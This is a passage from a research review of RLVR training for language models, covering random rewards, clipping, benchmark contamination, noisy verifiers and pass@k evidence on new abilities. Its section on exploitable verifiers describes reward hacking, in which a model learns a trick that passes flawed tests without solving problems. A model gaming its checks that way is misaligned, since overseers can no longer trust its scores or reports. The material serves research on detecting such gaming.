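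GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, so under a random reward every response has an expected advantage of zero, and without clipping the average update is zero too. This holds even when most of the model's responses are correct, because most of the penalized responses are then correct as well as most of the rewarded ones.

Individual updates are still nonzero, so the parameters take a random walk. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) compares the effect of sampling noise to genetic drift, the random change in how common a gene is in a small population. The fluctuations shrink as an option's probability approaches 0 or 1, so a policy that gets close to either value can stay there for a long time. Different runs may therefore end with very different behavior. But a random walk doesn't improve behavior on average, so a consistent gain needs another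 explanation.

### Does clipping cause the gain?

Shao and colleagues' main candidate explanation for the effect of random rewards is clipping, which restricts rare tokens more than common ones. When the reward is random, this restriction shifts the balance between increases and decreases in token probability, favoring whatever the model already tends to write.

To test this, Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three ways. Random rewards raised the score by about 21 points with clipping but produced no robust improvement without it, although some runs improved by chance. They left the exact mechanism to future work in the first version of the paper, but present clipping as the explanation in the abstract of the February 2026 revision.

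In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with the same model and similar settings and got nearly the opposite result. Scores often improved without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. They calculated that, for a single rollout, the ordinary update term is at least 17 times larger than the correction from clipping.

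That ratio is weaker evidence than it looks, because the ordinary terms have random signs and mostly cancel, while a clipping bias that always pushed the same way would add up. Over N rollouts, the sum of the ordinary terms grows like √N and the total bias like N, so the two could be equal after about 17², or roughly 300, rollouts, far fewer than training uses. The runs without clipping are better evidence, because they show that clipping isn't necessary for a gain.

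Chen and colleagues found that entropy fell with clipping and rose without it. Scores could improve in either case, so lower entropy can't be the general explanation for the improvements. Clipping also kept training stable. Without it, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model previously trained on DeepSeek-R1's output improved from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of random rewards, but its gradients exploded at around step 150 and its score dropped sharply.

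They propose instead that stronger models benefit more because random rewards do them less damage. If $n_c$ of the G rollouts are correct, they define the damage as the useful signal lost compared with a perfect verifier, and show that it averages

$$\frac{n_c(G-n_c)}{G}.$$

With 16 rollouts, this is 4 when eight are correct and 3 when twelve are. But the same formula gives the signal from a perfect verifier, so random rewards remove all of that signal on average, however strong the model is. A stronger model loses less only because a perfect verifier would have given it less signal. The analysis explains why a stronger model's score fluctuates less during training, but not why the score rises.

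### Old habits and remembered answers

Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 responses, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output. It was right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. After training with random rewards, it used code in up to 95.6% of responses.

If every response used code, and responses with code stayed as accurate as before, the overall score would be 60.9%, a gain of 11.5 points. More code alone would explain about half of the gain from random rewards. The share may be larger, because the score rose by 15 points without any training when Shao and colleagues made every response begin with a sentence announcing a solution in Python. The same sentence lowered the score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%, so writing code helps only a model that is good at it.

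Shao and colleagues also tried to block the habit by withholding the reward from responses that contained Python. Rewarding any boxed answer then no longer helped, but rewarding wrong answers helped as much as before on MATH-500. Other habits must therefore contribute, and they suggest that repeating less is one of them. The model still improved when the reward went only to correct answers without Python.

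The untrained model's score also depends heavily on the prompt. In a follow-up, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the same group found that one irrelevant prompt raised the score on MATH-500 by 19.4% (apparently percentage points) over Qwen's default prompt, nearly as much as training with random rewards did. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found that the base model did much worse with Qwen's official chat template, the standard text placed around a question. They conclude that much of the apparent gain from training only restored the accuracy the model already had without the template.

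They also tested whether the model had been trained on the benchmark. Given the first 60% of the text of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of problems and answered 53.6% correctly. The rates for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, Qwen completed none and answered 2% correctly.

To avoid this contamination, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems with up to about 20 numbers and trained on those. Correct rewards improved the model steadily. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain, and rewarding only wrong answers quickly damaged the model. Wu and colleagues attribute the earlier gains to remembered answers. But long arithmetic calls for different habits from competition mathematics, so this experiment can't fully separate the effects of memory and habit.

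Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked inside the trained model for signs of memorization. During training with wrong rewards, Qwen became more confident of the correct answers to MATH-500 problems but worse at predicting the text as a whole. Llama and OLMo got worse on both measures. Yan and colleagues could also raise or lower Qwen's performance on contaminated problems by strengthening or weakening particular neurons.

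Memory is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Yan and colleagues found that the score on Minerva, another mathematics benchmark, changed almost as much as the score on MATH-500. Yet when Wu and colleagues gave the model the first 60% of each Minerva problem, it could complete only 0.4% of them. On LiveMathBench, where the gain was small, the same questions improved under correct, wrong and random rewards. Yan and colleagues suggest that training on these rewards improved the format of the LiveMathBench solutions or brought out existing abilities.

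### The range of training problems

The effect of a random reward also depends on the training problems. Clay and colleagues gave every response a random reward between 0 and 1, and compared a narrow set of 100 mathematics problems with a broad set of 10,000 prompts. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the broad set came from real chatbot conversations. For OLMo 3, it was an even mix of mathematics, programming and instruction following.

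With the narrow set, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved, as in the original experiment. With the broad set, it barely improved on MATH and got worse on AMC, another collection of competition problems. The model's entropy jumped at the first step and stayed high.

OLMo 3 did not benefit from either set. On the broad set, a version already trained on example responses collapsed on all three tests after about 400 steps. On the narrow set, its entropy fell slightly and it got worse mostly at mathematics. Its accuracy on grade-school problems dropped from 86% to about 32%, while its score fell only from 65% to 62% on general knowledge and from 79% to 77% on instruction following.

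Clay and colleagues conclude that training on a narrow set of problems makes the policy settle on what it already tends to do, which helps if those tendencies are good. But the comparison doesn't isolate breadth, because the model also saw each of the 100 problems far more often than each of the 10,000. For Qwen, the two sets also differed in subject. Shao and colleagues got their gain from a much larger set of mathematics problems, so staying within one subject may matter more than using few problems.

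None of these explanations accounts for every result. The explanation based on prior habits has the best support, because prompts alone can produce much of the gain. But it is still unclear why random rewards strengthen those habits so consistently in Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

### Fixed error rates

Most faulty verifiers are right more often than chance. Suppose a verifier accepts correct responses with probability a and wrong ones with probability b, and the policy's true success rate is p. The average reward is then

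$$q = ap+b(1-p) = b+(a-b)p.$$

On average, a correct response earns $a-q=(a-b)(1-p)$ more than this, and a wrong one earns $(a-b)p$ less. In large groups, GRPO divides both by the standard deviation of the reward, so the gap between their average advantages is

$$\frac{a-b}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}.$$

The denominator is always positive, so the direction of learning depends only on Youden's index, J = a − b. The average update raises the success rate if the verifier accepts correct responses more often than wrong ones, lowers it if the verifier accepts wrong ones more often, and is zero if the verifier accepts both equally often.

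A verifier that rejects 10% of correct responses and accepts 20% of wrong ones has J = 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. On a problem with a success rate of 0.25, the average reward is 0.375 and its standard deviation is 0.484. Correct responses get an average advantage of +1.08 and wrong ones −0.36, compared with +1.73 and −0.58 under a perfect verifier. Although 40% of the rewarded responses are wrong, the update still favors correct responses on average, at 63% of the strength it would have under a perfect verifier.

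The same verifier does much more harm on hard problems. At a success rate of 0.01, the gap is only 17% of what a perfect verifier would give, and 96% of rewarded responses are wrong. A perfect verifier would give no signal for 92% of groups of eight. With this verifier, 84% of groups are active, but only 8% of all groups contain a correct response. Most updates therefore reinforce wrong answers at random, in groups where a perfect verifier would have produced no update.

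Rad and colleagues derived the condition on J and tested it by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems with groups of eight. They flipped the verifier's verdicts at random and averaged five runs for each setting. The untrained model solved 12.8% of the test problems.

| Wrong responses accepted | Correct responses rejected | J | pass@1 after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
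| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The results follow the predicted order. Training with the J = 0.7 verifier still produced almost three quarters of the full gain, while training with a slightly misleading verifier nearly destroyed the model's ability. With J = 0, the reward is random, and training produced almost none of the gain seen with Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

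At J = 0.3, rejecting correct responses did less harm than accepting wrong ones. The formula may explain this. At a success rate of 12.8%, the gap between the advantages of correct and wrong responses is 1.56 when the verifier rejects correct responses and 0.68 when it accepts wrong ones. Above a success rate of 50%, the order reverses, so accepting wrong responses should do less harm than rejecting correct ones on easy problems.

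Rad and colleagues also predict that any verifier with J above zero leads to the same final accuracy, and that its errors only slow training. Their runs lasted 1,410 steps, too few to show this. The prediction also holds only if every wrong response is equally likely to be accepted. Real tests tend to accept the same kinds of wrong response consistently, and a model can learn to produce them.

### Errors a model can exploit

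Suppose a programming model has two strategies. One is an honest attempt, which solves 30% of problems. The other is a trick that solves nothing but always passes the flawed test suite. At first, the policy uses the trick in one rollout in a thousand. Under Liu's formula for competing strategies, the ratio of tricks to honest attempts grows by a factor of $e^{0.7\tau}$, where τ is the amount of training.

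| τ | Rollouts using the trick | Average reward | True success rate | Wrong responses accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 30% | 30% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 3% | 32% | 29% | 5% |
| 10 | 52% | 67% | 14% | 61% |
| 15 | 97% | 98% | 1% | 98% |

Before training, the verifier looks almost perfect. The flaw in the tests stays the same during training, but the policy exploits it in more and more of its responses. At τ = 10, J is still 0.39, but the true success rate has halved. A positive J no longer guarantees progress because the verifier's errors are concentrated in one kind of wrong response, which receives more reward than an honest attempt.

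GRPO easily reinforces such a trick. With 512 rollouts per step, as in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training, a trick with a probability of 0.001 per rollout has a 40% chance of appearing in any step. It gets its largest advantage on problems so hard that it is the only accepted response in its group. Because the model uses the same parameters for every problem, the update also makes the trick more likely on other problems.

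Shao and colleagues deliberately rewarded a superficial feature and showed how quickly it can spread. They gave a reward of 1 to any response containing the word "python", whether or not its answer was correct. Within 20 steps, Qwen2.5-Math-7B went from using code in 65% of its responses to more than 99%. A feature that starts out rare would take longer to spread. Accuracy rose in the Qwen2.5-Math models, which are good at reasoning with code, but other models improved little.

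Developers who expect exploitation can build in defenses. Clay and colleagues write that models trained with partial credit often repeat early steps that are known to earn it. For their AIME problem, they therefore subtracted 0.3 from the reward when the model reasoned in circles without reaching a correct answer, and 0.5 when it didn't put a final answer in a box. They also made the reward rise steeply for later steps to keep the model from stopping halfway. They did not report a run without these defenses, so their results don't show how much exploitation they prevented.

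A smooth training curve doesn't show that a model is learning the right thing. *Stable but Wrong* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a simulated one-legged robot learned first from the true reward and then from one with a constant bias. Its policy kept updating without any sign of numerical trouble, while its performance under the true reward declined. The paper reports a similar pattern in a Qwen model trained to imitate wrong solutions to grade-school problems, where accuracy fell along with the training loss. That experiment used ordinary supervised training, not RLVR.

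### Which controls a study needs

A higher score after RLVR does not by itself show that the reward taught a skill. The most direct control is to repeat the training with a random reward and keep everything else the same. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, correct rewards beat random ones by only 7.7 points. This gap is not an exact measure of what the correct rewards taught, because the two kinds of training may improve the model in different ways. With correct rewards, for example, the model used code more at first, then less as it got better at reasoning in words.

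A second control rewards any response in the right format, which shows how much of the gain comes from the model learning to format its answers. Results with random rewards vary a lot from run to run, so both controls need several random seeds.

The comparison with the base model should also be fair. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat its base model prompted with a few worked examples, which requires no training. Because Qwen's score depends so much on the prompt, researchers should also test its base model with and without the chat template.

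Shao and colleagues recommend testing any new reward on several model families. They found that two published methods, one that trains on the model's own majority answers and one that trains on a single problem, worked consistently on Qwen models but often failed on others. Newly written or generated test problems guard against models recalling answers they saw in training, and they work best if they are similar enough to the original benchmark to require the same skills.

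None of these controls would catch an exploited verifier, because the trick may work on new problems too. Catching one requires an independent check of responses the verifier has accepted. In the example above, reading 20 accepted responses before training would have a 6% chance of finding the trick, but reading 20 at τ = 5, when the true success rate has fallen by only one percentage point, would have an 88% chance.

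## Do trained models solve problems their base models cannot?

Even when researchers have ruled out memorized answers and exploited verifiers, a higher score can mean either that training gave the model a new ability or that it made an existing one more reliable. The evidence is mixed. In the largest comparisons on standard mathematics benchmarks, more problems became unsolvable after training than became solvable. But in controlled experiments where the base model knew the separate steps of a solution and rarely combined them, the trained model found solutions that the base model failed to find in a thousand attempts. Researchers disagree partly about what counts as a new ability.

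### Three meanings of a new ability

Suppose a base model solves a problem once in 2,000 attempts, and after training it succeeds half the time. Training changed only how often the model succeeds, since the base model could already solve the problem. For a user, however, this is a new ability, because nobody would generate and check 2,000 answers.

A stricter definition counts a problem as newly solved only if the base model failed every one of a stated number of attempts. Most published comparisons use this definition, and their results depend on the number of attempts chosen. The base model in this example has a 94% chance of failing all of 128 attempts, but a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 10,000.

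The strictest definition of a new ability requires a method of reasoning that the base model never shows. Success rates can't show that a method is new, because a model can solve a new problem by carrying out an old method with fewer mistakes. Researchers have to examine the reasoning itself, which is easiest in artificial tasks where a program can check every step.

Improvements in familiar steps can also compound into a large change in what a model can solve. If a solution has 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time, independently of the others, it completes the whole solution about once in a million attempts. Its chance of solving the problem within 1,024 attempts is only 0.1%. If practice on easier problems raises the success rate of each step to 90%, the model completes the solution 12% of the time without having learned any new steps.

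### What a run of failures can show

The highest success rate p at which a base model would still fail k independent attempts in a row 5% of the time satisfies

$$(1-p)^k=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/k}\approx\frac{3}{k},$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After k failures, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below roughly 3/k. We can't say that it is zero, because every smaller rate fits the failures at least as well.

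| Failures in a row | Upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 16 | 17% |
| 128 | 2.3% |
| 1,024 | 0.29% |
| 16,384 | 0.018% |

The bound applies to a single problem. If a benchmark had 1,000 problems and the base model solved each at a rate of 0.29%, the model would still fail all 1,024 attempts on about 50 of them. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, therefore asks only whether a successful solution is likely enough to turn up within a feasible number of attempts. The answer depends on the sampling settings as well as the model.

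Answers to the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone guessing at random would have a 64% chance of getting a problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts. A high pass@k on such problems therefore doesn't prove that the model can reason its way to the answer.

Both models should also get the same number of attempts. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) criticize comparisons in which the trained model gets many attempts and the base model only one or five. When they matched the number of attempts, the prompts and the dataset versions, several widely cited gains shrank substantially or disappeared.

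### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that base models overtake their trained versions when both get enough attempts. They tested the models on six mathematics benchmarks, from grade-school problems to the 2024 AIME. The base models were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

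The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then took the lead on every benchmark. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points with 128 attempts. Even trained models that started nearly 30 points ahead on the AIME eventually fell behind. Results were similar for programming, where passing every test by luck is nearly impossible, and for mathematics problems with images.

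Yue and colleagues checked for lucky answers in mathematics by reading the reasoning on problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model had 25 such grade-school problems, with at least one sound solution for 24; the trained model had at least one for 23 of its 25. On the AIME, they found sound reasoning for five of six base-model problems, after leaving out one ambiguous case, and for four of six trained-model problems. The base model's successes on hard problems were therefore not mostly guesses, though the AIME check covers very few problems.

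The base model solved nearly all the AIME problems that the trained model solved. Yue and colleagues also argued that the base model already contains the trained model's reasoning. As evidence, they used perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns higher probability, on average, to each token of a text. For two AIME problems, the base model's perplexity on the trained model's responses was about as low as on the more typical of its own responses.

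Perplexity is a per-token average, so it is weak evidence of how likely a whole response is. If one response of 1,000 tokens has a perplexity of 1.20 under the base model and another has 1.21, the first is about 4,000 times as likely. Low perplexity shows that the base model tends to assign high probability to each token of the trained model's responses, but it doesn't show that the base model would produce the same solution in a realistic number of attempts.

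Distillation did widen the range of problems a model could solve. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained to copy DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, beat the original at every k, so a model of this size can learn to solve more problems from a stronger model's examples. In an RLVR run that Yue and colleagues followed, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, but pass@256 fell. Using 32 rollouts per problem instead of 8 improved pass@k slightly, but the base model still scored higher at large k. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would change this.

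### Problems gained and lost

ProRL, short for prolonged reinforcement learning, is an attempt to get past this limit by training for longer. It starts from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. Like DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training, it periodically resets the reference policy used in the drift penalty. According to Tu and colleagues, its developers reported that the trained model found solutions that sampling from the starting model did not, with the largest gains where the starting model had struggled.

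In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), including four of ProRL's developers, tested ProRL and other trained models with far more attempts. They gave each model up to 8,192 attempts per problem in mathematics and up to 16,384 on some puzzles, then counted the problems that only the trained model or only its base model had solved.

| Trained model | Solved before and after | Gained | Lost |
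|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 |
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |
| OLMo 2 1B (mathematics only) | 761 | 83 | 104 |

Every trained model lost more problems than it gained. On the 2024 AIME, the model ProRL started from solved 28 of 30 problems within 8,192 attempts, while ProRL solved 25.

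Chance accounts for some of the entries in both columns. If two models each solve a problem once in 8,192 attempts on average, there is a 23% chance that only the first finds a solution in 8,192 attempts, and the same chance that only the second does. But these errors are equally likely in both directions, so they can't explain why ProRL's first version lost more than four times as many problems as it gained.

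The room for improvement also matters. ProRL's starting model solved 91% of the mathematics problems, and ProRL solved 5 of the remaining 136 (4%). The starting model for the OLMo 2 entry solved only 56%, and its trained version solved 83 of the remaining 682 (12%).

ProRL's gains came mostly outside mathematics, in puzzles such as coloring a graph or completing a one-dimensional pattern. Wu and colleagues give two explanations. In some puzzles, the base model could already produce the right fragments and learned during training to combine them. In others, it had some ability to solve the puzzle but often gave the answer in a form the verifier rejected. They conclude that gains never come from solutions absent from the base model, but no finite number of attempts could establish that.

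Wu and colleagues also compared RLVR with supervised training, in which the model learns to copy worked solutions. Both runs started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and used the same dataset. With 256 attempts per problem on six mathematics benchmarks, the supervised model solved 101 problems that the base model did not, and failed on 50 that the base model solved. The RLVR model gained 48 and lost 112. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to the training objective. However, the supervised model was also trained on solutions it had not generated, and this extra information could account for much of its advantage.

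### Scoring the reasoning as well as the answer

If a base model's correct answers often come from faulty reasoning, pass@k overstates what it can do. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, propose a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if the answer and the chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning written before the answer, are both correct. Suppose a base model reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning on 1% of attempts and never through sound reasoning. Its pass@1024 is almost 1, while its CoT-Pass@1024 is 0.

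Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained using DAPO, the GRPO variant described earlier. Under ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up, as in Yue and colleagues' study. Under the stricter measure, the trained model kept a clear lead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME up to k = 1,024. The 2025 exam is the better test because it appeared after the base model's training data ended. The two models differed little on two easier benchmarks, where the base model quickly found sound solutions, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva. Wen and colleagues suggest this is because Minerva has many physics problems and free-form answers, while the training problems were all mathematics with whole-number answers.

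Wen and colleagues offer a theory of how rewarding only the final answer can improve the reasoning. The answer serves as an imperfect verifier of the reasoning, so the condition on Youden's index applies again. If sound reasoning leads to correct answers more often than faulty reasoning does, the average update in large groups favors sound reasoning. They acknowledge that the condition can fail when a model has learned a faulty shortcut that gives correct answers.

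Even when the condition holds, faulty reasoning can persist for a long time. After 180 steps of the paper's own training run, the model answered most of the easier training problems correctly almost every time, but a substantial fraction of those correct answers still relied on flawed reasoning.

The weak point of the AIME comparison is its use of a model to check the solutions. There were too many to read by hand, so Wen and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They ran it several times on each solution and got similar results whether a solution had to pass one check, most of them or all of them. They also confirmed some of the model's results on difficult problems by hand.

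This procedure would not remove a bias that affects every verdict. On the 2024 AIME, Wu and colleagues measured an average response length of 1,247 tokens for Qwen2.5-32B and 6,908 for its DAPO-trained version. Wen and colleagues require reasoning to be complete as well as accurate, so the judge may reject short solutions that skip steps but are otherwise sound. This could partly explain why Yue and colleagues, who read solutions by hand, judged base models more favorably. The stricter measure still shows that training improved the quality of the written reasoning, but the size of the gap depends on a judge that may be biased toward the trained model's style.

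### When sixteen attempts are too few

Some of the evidence for new abilities comes from comparisons that allow only a few attempts per problem. In *Adaptive Guidance Accelerates Reinforcement Learning of Reasoning Models* (2025), Nath, Lau and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, trained five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on mathematics, science and programming. They divided the gains from training into two parts.

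They took the problems that each untrained model got wrong when it always chose the most likely next token, and looked at which of these the trained model got right. If the untrained model had solved one of these problems at least once in 16 sampled attempts, they counted it as self-distillation, meaning the model had learned to produce reliably what it could already produce sometimes. If all 16 attempts had failed, they counted it as a capability gain.

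Each model learned to answer about a quarter of the problems it initially got wrong. Self-distillation accounted for most of this progress at every size, but every model also had some capability gains. The larger models solved fewer new problems because they started with fewer unsolved ones (1,532 for the largest model and 3,195 for the smallest).

Many of these capability gains could still be abilities the base model already had. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 44% chance of failing all 16 attempts, and training can easily strengthen a solution that appears once in 20 attempts. The share of problems the base model could not solve is therefore probably smaller than reported. Nath and colleagues chose 16 attempts to match the number of rollouts per problem in training, so their figures are more informative about what GRPO could have learned from directly than about what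 the base model could solve.

*KARL* (2026), which trained a model to search through documents, has the same limitation. After three rounds of training, the model's best score in two attempts exceeded the starting model's best score in 16. The paper treats this as evidence that training taught the model something it didn't already know, but training could produce a similar result by making the model more reliable on problems it could already solve. For example, if training raised the success rate on every problem from 10% to 60%, the starting model would solve 81% of problems within 16 attempts and the trained model would solve 84% within two.

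### Experiments that control what the base model knows

Nobody outside the developer knows exactly what data a commercial base model was pretrained on, but a researcher who trains a small model from scratch can decide which skills it learns before RLVR and then check what RLVR adds.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, did this with a model of 100 million parameters. They generated word problems from diagrams of which quantities depend on which others, so a program could check every step of a solution. The model's pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They ran GRPO on problems from different ranges of difficulty and counted a solution as correct only if all its steps were correct.

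On problems with 2 to 10 operations, RLVR raised pass@1 but never pass@128. The base model already solved nearly all of them within 128 attempts, so pass@128 could hardly rise. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model sometimes solved, raised pass@128 by up to 42 points. It also helped on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model had almost never solved. Starting training with the hardest problems did not produce the same gains.

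A second experiment varied the stories in which the arithmetic appeared. The base model learned long problems in one setting, such as animals in a zoo, and saw only the simplest problems, if any, in another, such as teachers in a school. When the second setting was missing from pretraining or made up 0.1% of it, RLVR failed to transfer the longer reasoning to it. With 1%, RLVR succeeded even on problems with 20 operations. The base model therefore needed only some simple examples from the new setting for RLVR to extend the longer reasoning to it.

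### How training can build a new method

These results show that the trained model finds solutions the base model rarely finds, but not whether it uses a new method. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) studies this with a puzzle in which the model shortens a string of letters until one letter is left. The rules set which groups of letters it can replace. If one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", then "bae" becomes "bc" and finally "a".

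In pretraining, the model saw only single applications of these rules. Abdulsalam and colleagues then limited each response to 256 tokens, too few to solve the harder puzzles one rule at a time. The model had to combine steps to solve them, for instance by replacing "bae" with "a" directly. The reward depended only on the format and the final letter.

The base model made 1,024 attempts at each of 80 puzzles, 16 at each of five difficulty levels. It solved 10, 3 and 1 of the puzzles at the first three levels, and none at the last two. It failed all 16,384 attempts at each of those two levels, so its average success rate there was probably below 0.018%. After GRPO training, the model reliably solved such puzzles within 16 attempts, including at levels absent from the training set.

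At first the model got better at applying single rules. Steps that combined rules became more common after about 5,000 training iterations and outnumbered single-rule steps after about 12,500. By the end, most of the combined steps were ones the model had discovered earlier, so it was reusing a stable set of shortcuts.

A comparison with another method suggests how GRPO selected them. Rejection fine-tuning also samples from the current policy but learns only by copying successful responses. It improved faster at first and then stopped improving. It also produced many invalid shortcuts, because a response can reach the right letter despite containing an invalid step, and copying the response reinforces that step too. GRPO compares successes with failures. If n of the G responses succeed, and a shortcut appears in $k^+$ of the successes and $k^-$ of the failures, GRPO reinforces it in proportion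 to

$$\frac{k^+}{n}-\frac{k^-}{G-n}.$$

Suppose 4 of 16 responses succeed, and a shortcut's score is the share of successes that contain it minus the share of failures that do. A valid shortcut that appears in three successes and two failures scores 0.75 − 0.17 = +0.58, so it becomes more common. An invalid shortcut that appears in two successes and eight failures scores 0.50 − 0.67 = −0.17, so it becomes rarer even though half of the successful responses contain it.

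This is the clearest evidence that RLVR can build a method that the base model did not learn in pretraining. GRPO can reinforce only what the policy samples, so each shortcut must first have appeared by chance, but not all of them had to be likely under the base model. A shortcut discovered on easy puzzles makes a slightly harder puzzle solvable, and success there can reinforce the next shortcut. The final method can therefore be extremely improbable under the base model, even if each stage was likely enough for the policy to sample at the time.

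Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar result on simplifying logic circuits with Qwen3-4B, a language model with ordinary pretraining. Within 16 attempts, the trained model found valid short solutions that its starting policy rarely found in 1,024. It also applied the new steps to circuits with different variables. Both tasks reward shortcuts made from a small set of exact rules, but much of mathematics is less orderly.

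### Training partway through pretraining

If the effect of RLVR depends heavily on the base model's existing abilities, it should change as pretraining progresses. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and saved copies along the way. They then trained each copy in several ways, including GRPO applied directly and GRPO after supervised training on worked solutions.

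After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, direct RLVR raised pass@1 on grade-school problems from about 2% to 18%, and it also raised pass@32. When supervised training came first, it raised pass@32 by a large amount, and the RLVR that followed lowered it slightly. Bansal and colleagues conclude that earlier supervised training causes the narrowing that other researchers attribute to RLVR. They suggest that a model has less left to discover once it has seen solutions to the training problems.

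The evidence supports a more limited claim, because pass@32 is a poor test for rare solutions. A model that fails all 32 attempts at a problem could still have a success rate of up to 9%, and in Yue and colleagues' study the base models often overtook the trained ones only after many more attempts. A direct run that seems to solve new problems at k = 32 could still fall behind its base model at k = 1,000.

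Results from the earliest copies were also unstable. An accompanying blog post, *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026), explains that the reported result for each of these copies is the best of four runs with different random seeds. In one less favorable run from the 4-billion-token copy, pass@1 barely improved and pass@32 fell, although the reward during training looked almost the same. The instability disappeared after about 10 billion tokens.

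Direct RLVR worked less well on competition problems. A larger model started from a higher score but did not gain more from RLVR. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to pretraining increased the gains substantially. This is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' finding that the model must already have the relevant basic skills for RLVR to work.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies differ in several ways at once, and some of their conclusions are compatible.

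| Study | Starting model | Task | Most attempts | More problems solvable after RLVR? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues | Mostly Qwen2.5 | Standard benchmarks | 1,024 | No |
| Wu and colleagues | Mostly trained on DeepSeek-R1's output | Mathematics, science, puzzles | 16,384 | No, more lost than gained |
| Bansal and colleagues | Partway through pretraining | Grade-school mathematics | 32 | Yes, without supervised training first |
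| Zhang and colleagues | Pretrained on short problems | Longer problems of the same type | 128 | Yes, with training just beyond its range |
| Abdulsalam and colleagues | Pretrained on single rules | Puzzles that need combined steps | 1,024 | Yes |

The choice of task probably explains more of the disagreement than any other factor. On a benchmark where the base model eventually solves 91% of the problems, training can add few new solutions and could lose many. In the controlled experiments, the base model fails most of the hard problems but can already perform the steps they require. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this difference could reconcile the two sides, and the higher rate of gains for OLMo 2 in Wu and colleagues' counts is consistent with that explanation.

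In experiments with three small language models, Qu found that a model could carry out every step reliably and still fail to improve under RLVR, because it never produced a complete solution during training. RLVR started working after a modest amount of supervised practice in combining the steps. In Abdulsalam and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, 60% of the training puzzles were short enough to solve with single rules, which gave the model some correct solutions to learn from.

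Some "base" models have already learned indirectly from RLVR. ProRL, Skywork-OR1 and the two Nemotron models all started from models trained to copy the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, which had itself been through RLVR. If such a starting model already solves a problem, that ability may have come from DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning. These comparisons therefore test whether another round of RLVR adds anything, but they can't show what RLVR adds to a model that has only been pretrained.

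Earlier supervised training, which Bansal and colleagues suggest as a cause of narrowing, can't be the whole explanation, because narrowing also occurred in Yue and colleagues' mathematics runs, which had no separate supervised stage either. The difference may lie in pretraining. *Reasoning or Memorization?* found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete more than half of the MATH-500 problems from their opening text, so its pretraining data may have included many worked solutions.

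Longer training helps in some settings and hurts in others. In Abdulsalam and colleagues' puzzles, the new methods appeared only after thousands of iterations. But when Wu and colleagues followed a DAPO run on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, pass@256 on a set of olympiad problems fell from 88.0% to 79.7% over 300 steps. On the 2025 AIME, the number of problems solved within 256 attempts rose from 21 to 22 and then dropped to 20. More steps seem to help when each new success helps the model solve harder problems, and to hurt when the model mostly practices what it can already do.

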